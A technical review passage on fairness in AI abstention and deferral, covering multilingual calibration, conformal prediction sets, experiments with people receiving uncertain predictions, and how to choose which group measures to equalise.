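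Languages are a less artificial grouping than difficulty levels, especially since Salem and colleagues defined those levels by the model's own confidence. Yao and colleagues applied a similar safety margin to each language in MASSIVE, with a 5% error limit and 90% confidence. With 500 labels per language, this method found a usable threshold in 87% of trials for Microsoft's system, 78% for Perplexity's and 18% for gpt-6-luna. Counting failed trials as zero coverage, Perplexity's system answered 78% of English requests but an average of only 46% across the other languages. The limit protects speakers of other languages from extra errors by giving them fewer automatic answers.

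### How instruction tuning changes confidence

Most language models go through *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, usually in English and a few other widely used languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that instruction tuning raises models' confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

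The table shows averages over the 42 languages of the GlobalMMLU exam after tuning on one dataset, OpenHermes. The last column for each measure shows the results when label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 is added during tuning.

| Model | Accuracy: untuned | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing | ECE: untuned | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
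| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Label smoothing prevented most of the damage to calibration without any data in the neglected languages. But Huang and colleagues did not measure whether confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and in image classifiers label smoothing made abstention worse. An operator with labelled questions in the language can avoid the risk of worse abstention by tuning without smoothing and recalibrating afterwards.

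Instruction tuning can also make confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared tuned and untuned models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. Tuning generally improved this ranking but worsened calibration when confidence was measured by token probability or agreement between samples. For stated confidence, tuning improved calibration.

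This trade-off favours operators who use token probabilities, because Platt scaling can correct the calibration while keeping the better ranking. The evidence covers only widely used languages, including English, French, Hindi and Japanese. English was the best calibrated overall, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. Calibration still differed between languages after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

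In 81 experiments with fine-tuning on the task itself, Du and colleagues found that skill learned from English examples carried over to Tamil. A few thousand examples in the weaker language reduced large accuracy losses, but neither more data nor updating all the model's parameters eliminated them. The size of the loss depended heavily on the pretrained model. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 were 14 to 18 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 lost only 3 to 6 points. One developer's models lost 15 points when built on Qwen3.8 and 3 points when built on Gemma 4. An operator serving Tamil speakers could therefore get far more additional correct answers by choosing a different pretrained model than by adjusting a threshold.

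## Experiments with people who receive uncertain predictions

When a classifier's confidence on a request in Swahili or Javanese falls below a threshold, the speaker's outcome depends on how a person handles the request. Researchers usually evaluate abstention by scoring only the answered cases, or by assuming that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. Recent experiments with real decision-makers cast doubt on that assumption.

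### Lists of possible answers

An unsure classifier can do something between answering and abstaining. In conformal prediction, the method that Octadion and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, it returns a list of labels, which is longer when the model is less sure. To make 90% of the lists contain the right answer, the operator follows three steps:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model didn't train on, and score how badly the true label fits the model's output in each. A simple score is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
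2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For each new case, list every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled cases, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 0.15 goes on the list. A photograph with a probability of 0.90 for "guitarist" gets a list of one. A photograph with 0.40 for "guitarist", 0.30 for "singer" and 0.20 for "speaker" gets a list of three.

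The method works because a new case from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its true label therefore has a 90% chance of being on the list. This holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists.

Researchers use *coverage* to mean the share of a system's lists that contain the right label, which differs from the share of cases that a model answers. The lists can contain the right label 90% of the time even if only half of them narrow the choice to one label. *Set coverage* is a clearer name for the first measure.

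The basic guarantee is *marginal*: it holds on average over all cases, so it can fail for a single group, as it did for waterbirds on land. *Group-conditional* conformal prediction, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, follows the three steps separately for each group, so every group gets its own 90% guarantee. If the model and scoring method are fixed, the only way to raise a group's set coverage is to add labels to its lists.

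### Equal set coverage and unequal help

Many researchers had accepted equal set coverage as the standard of fairness for such lists. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether it leads to fairer decisions. They recruited 600 paid participants online for three tasks:

- In FACET, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The groups were the apparent ages of the people in the photographs.
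- In BiosBias, they read a short biography and chose from 10 occupations. The groups were women and men.
- In RAVDESS, they heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose from eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

Each task had 200 participants, divided at random into four equal arms. The control arm received no help. The second arm saw marginal lists, the third saw group-conditional lists, and the fourth saw lists from a method that targets an average length and has no conformal guarantee. After 20 practice rounds, each participant classified 50 cases.

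The researchers defined *disparate impact* as the largest difference between groups in how much the lists raised accuracy over the control arm. Their formal analysis used a regression that accounted for case difficulty and repeated answers by the same person, and expressed each change in accuracy as an odds ratio. If unaided participants are right 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise their accuracy to about 67%, and one of 0.91 would lower it to about 58%.

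| Task | Group | Odds ratio, marginal lists | Odds ratio, group-conditional lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| | Unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| BiosBias | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| RAVDESS | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

In each task, the highest odds ratio divided by the lowest measures how unequally the lists helped the groups, where 1 means equal benefit.

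| Task | Set coverage gap: marginal | Group-conditional | List length gap: marginal | Group-conditional | Unequal benefit: marginal | Group-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 11.4 points | 2.6 | 0.75 labels | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| BiosBias | 2.7 points | 0.0 | 0.03 labels | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| RAVDESS | 3.9 points | 0.6 | 0.07 labels | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, equalising set coverage across groups made the benefit to participants more uneven. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to list length. Group-conditional calibration lengthens the lists for groups that the model finds hard and shortens them for easy groups, and a long list rules out few answers. On photographs of older people, participants with group-conditional lists did slightly worse than participants with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the FACET test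 set had only 91 such photographs. The agreement between the three tasks is stronger evidence than any single odds ratio.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the average length of the lists, or the share of lists with a single label. But in their own experiment on BiosBias, equal length didn't ensure equal benefit. The average length of the lists without a guarantee differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet their unequal benefit was 1.34, about the same as for group-conditional lists.

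### Equal list length as a target

Experiments with people are expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, replaced the participants with language models. They repeated the three tasks, added one on predicting income from census records, and compared five ways of building the lists. On each task, benefit tended to be more unequal with methods that had smaller gaps in coverage, and less unequal with methods that had smaller gaps in list length.

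The language models are a rough substitute for people. They reproduced the finding that group-conditional lists were less fair than marginal ones, but not the size of the difference. On RAVDESS, the most-helped group gained 28% more than the least-helped group with human participants and 79% more with a language model. On BiosBias, it gained 33% more with human participants and 8% more with a language model.

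Liu and colleagues favour *label-clustered* conformal prediction, which sets separate cut-offs for clusters of labels instead of groups of people. If "singer" and "speaker" are hard to recognise and "tennis player" is easy, the two kinds of label can have different cut-offs, but each cut-off is the same for everyone. Another method, which limits list length directly, gave the most equal benefit on FACET and BiosBias, but its lists were longer on average and improved accuracy less.

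Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tilted Mondrian* that average list length can also mislead, because it depends on how a group's members are spread over easy and hard cases. For example, 80% of the women in a dataset might work in occupations that are easy to recognise, but only 20% of the men.

| | Average list length: women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Easy occupations | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Hard occupations | 4.0 | 3.5 |
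| All occupations | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Women have shorter lists than men overall but longer ones in both kinds of occupation. An operator who shortened the men's lists to close the overall gap would disadvantage women further within each occupation. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing the groups again after weighting them to have similar cases. Their adjustment method shifts scores within each occupation to narrow gaps in set coverage there, while keeping the guarantee for each group as a whole.

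### Clinicians' decisions after a model abstains

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what 259 American clinicians do when a model abstains. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

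Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen half saw all the model's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table covers only the decisions affected by this choice.

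| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that an abstention does not indicate whether the patient has the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or may have paid more attention to the diagnoses the model did show. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The clinicians who had used them were also more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the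 difference.

Jabbour and colleagues don't report results by patient group, but the finding matters for any group with a high abstention rate. Suppose a hospital's model abstains for 40% of the sick patients in one group and 10% in another, and each abstention raises the chance of a missed treatment by 11 percentage points. Abstention would then cause 4.4 extra missed treatments per 100 sick patients in the first group and 1.1 in the second, even if clinicians treated both groups alike.

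The mix of deferred cases also affects reviewers' accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer 10% of all images, the methods deferred 38 to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth", without telling them the mix or whether their answers were right. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when they made up half of the images but 62% when they made up 90%.

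People did worse on whichever class was more common, probably because they expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, they switched to the other answer, often wrongly. The groups in this experiment were classes of image rather than groups of people, but deferred cases can be just as lopsided when base rates differ between groups of people. For example, the scheme of Canetti and colleagues sends a judge mostly future offenders from one group and mostly non-offenders from another.

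Research on fair deferral in medicine still relies largely on simulated reviewers. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each patient group and another network that routes each image to one or more of the classifiers, a clinician or both. The system needs no group labels for new patients. They measured performance by AUROC, averaged over different levels of clinician involvement and reduced for differences between groups. On four collections of medical images, the system scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best alternative.

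The simulated clinicians were right 92 to 98% of the time, and their mistakes were random regardless of how hard the image was. In the respiratory study, clinicians without AI were right 62% of the time, on cases that the model mostly got wrong. Zhang and colleagues present their simulation as a controlled way to compare methods. It can't show whether real patients in each group would benefit equally.

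### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

An operator could show an uncertain prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this *selective friction* and compare it with *selective abstention* under UK law. They work through two hypothetical uses, a lender assessing loan applications and a judge considering the risk of reoffending, but did not run an experiment.

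Both interventions apply when the *entropy* of the prediction exceeds a threshold. For a probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction, measured in bits, is 1 when the predicted probability p of one class is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Selecting predictions with entropy above 0.9 selects those with p between about 0.32 and 0.68. This is the same as selecting predictions with confidence below 0.68, so a group with many low-confidence predictions will receive more abstentions or warnings.

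Under abstention, applicants from such a group wait longer for a manual review, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures because the lender has less data on one person's group. With a warning, everyone goes through the same procedure, but the officer may misuse the information. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the model narrowly favours an applicant and the officer overrules it. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most decision-makers who overruled an algorithm did no better than chance.

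The main legal risk is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but a lender that withholds predictions would have to explain why a less harmful option, such as recalibration or a warning, would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that warnings are easier to defend, because they keep the prediction available and don't send people through a separate process. They consider direct discrimination unlikely in either case, since entropy is too loosely connected to race or sex.

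Public bodies have an additional duty to investigate possible discrimination. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias, even though nobody had proved the software was biased.

Data protection law creates a different incentive, which might lead a company to add a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions but gives people safeguards, including the right to contest a decision. These safeguards may not apply if the decision has "meaningful human involvement". Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

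Whether warnings lead to better decisions is still unknown. The respiratory study can't answer this because its clinicians saw either a prediction without a warning or no prediction. An experiment would need to show predictions both with and without warnings and measure how often reviewers overrule the model for each group.

### What to equalise

An operator could give groups equal abstention rates, equal error rates on answered cases, or equal final outcomes. These aims can conflict even when the reviewer is equally good with every group.

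Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 cases each. Group A has 600 clear cases and 400 unclear ones, while B has 400 clear and 600 unclear. The model is wrong on 10% of clear cases and 40% of unclear ones. A reviewer is wrong on 10% of unclear cases and has time for 500 cases, which the operator picks at random from the unclear ones.

| Equalised measure | Deferred: A | Deferred: B | Errors on answered cases: A | Errors on answered cases: B | Final errors: A | Final errors: B |
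|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 250 | 250 | 16% | 24% | 145 | 205 |
| Error rate on answered cases | 100 | 400 | 20% | 20% | 190 | 160 |
| Final errors | 150 | 350 | 19% | 22% | 175 | 175 |

Every row has 350 final errors, because each review prevents the same number of errors on average in either group. The choice of measure only changes how those errors are divided between the groups. Equalising the error rate on answered cases leaves A with more final errors than B, although A has fewer unclear cases. It also makes four times as many people in B wait for a review.

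The last row depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer were wrong on 30% of B's cases instead of 10%, the same deferrals would leave B with 245 final errors and A with 175. An operator therefore can't equalise outcomes without measuring reviewers' errors in each group.

Equal set coverage is another standard, and it can differ greatly from the other three. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports on models that screen people for heart disease. Cases go to a clinician when their prediction set contains both labels.

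| | Ages 18–39 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage with a shared cut-off | 99% | 82% |
| Deferred with a shared cut-off | 3.5% | 58.6% |
| Set coverage with group cut-offs | 90% | 90% |
| Deferred with group cut-offs | – | 71.2% |

With the shared cut-off, 44% of the single answers for the oldest group were wrong. The figures imply that about 35% were still wrong with group cut-offs, even though more cases were deferred. In the youngest group, lowering the share of lists that contained the correct answer to 90% left 9.5% of people with an empty list. Keeping the shared cut-off for the youngest adults and using group cut-offs for everyone else worked better than applying either policy to everyone, under every weighting of benefits and drawbacks the researchers tried.

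Cresswell and colleagues measure how much each group gains from using AI. If an AI tool helps every group equally, any gap that existed without it remains. Comparing gains is a reasonable test of whether the tool itself adds to inequality, but a hospital that already misses more illness in one group may want the tool to help that group most.

Unequal abstention can be justified when one group's cases are harder, as Mitton and colleagues argue for older students, if the people who take over handle those cases well. Final outcomes are the most direct check on this, and a hospital can often learn the correct diagnosis later. But a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. It can still compare how often each group's applications go to manual review, how long the applicants wait and how often loan officers overrule the model.
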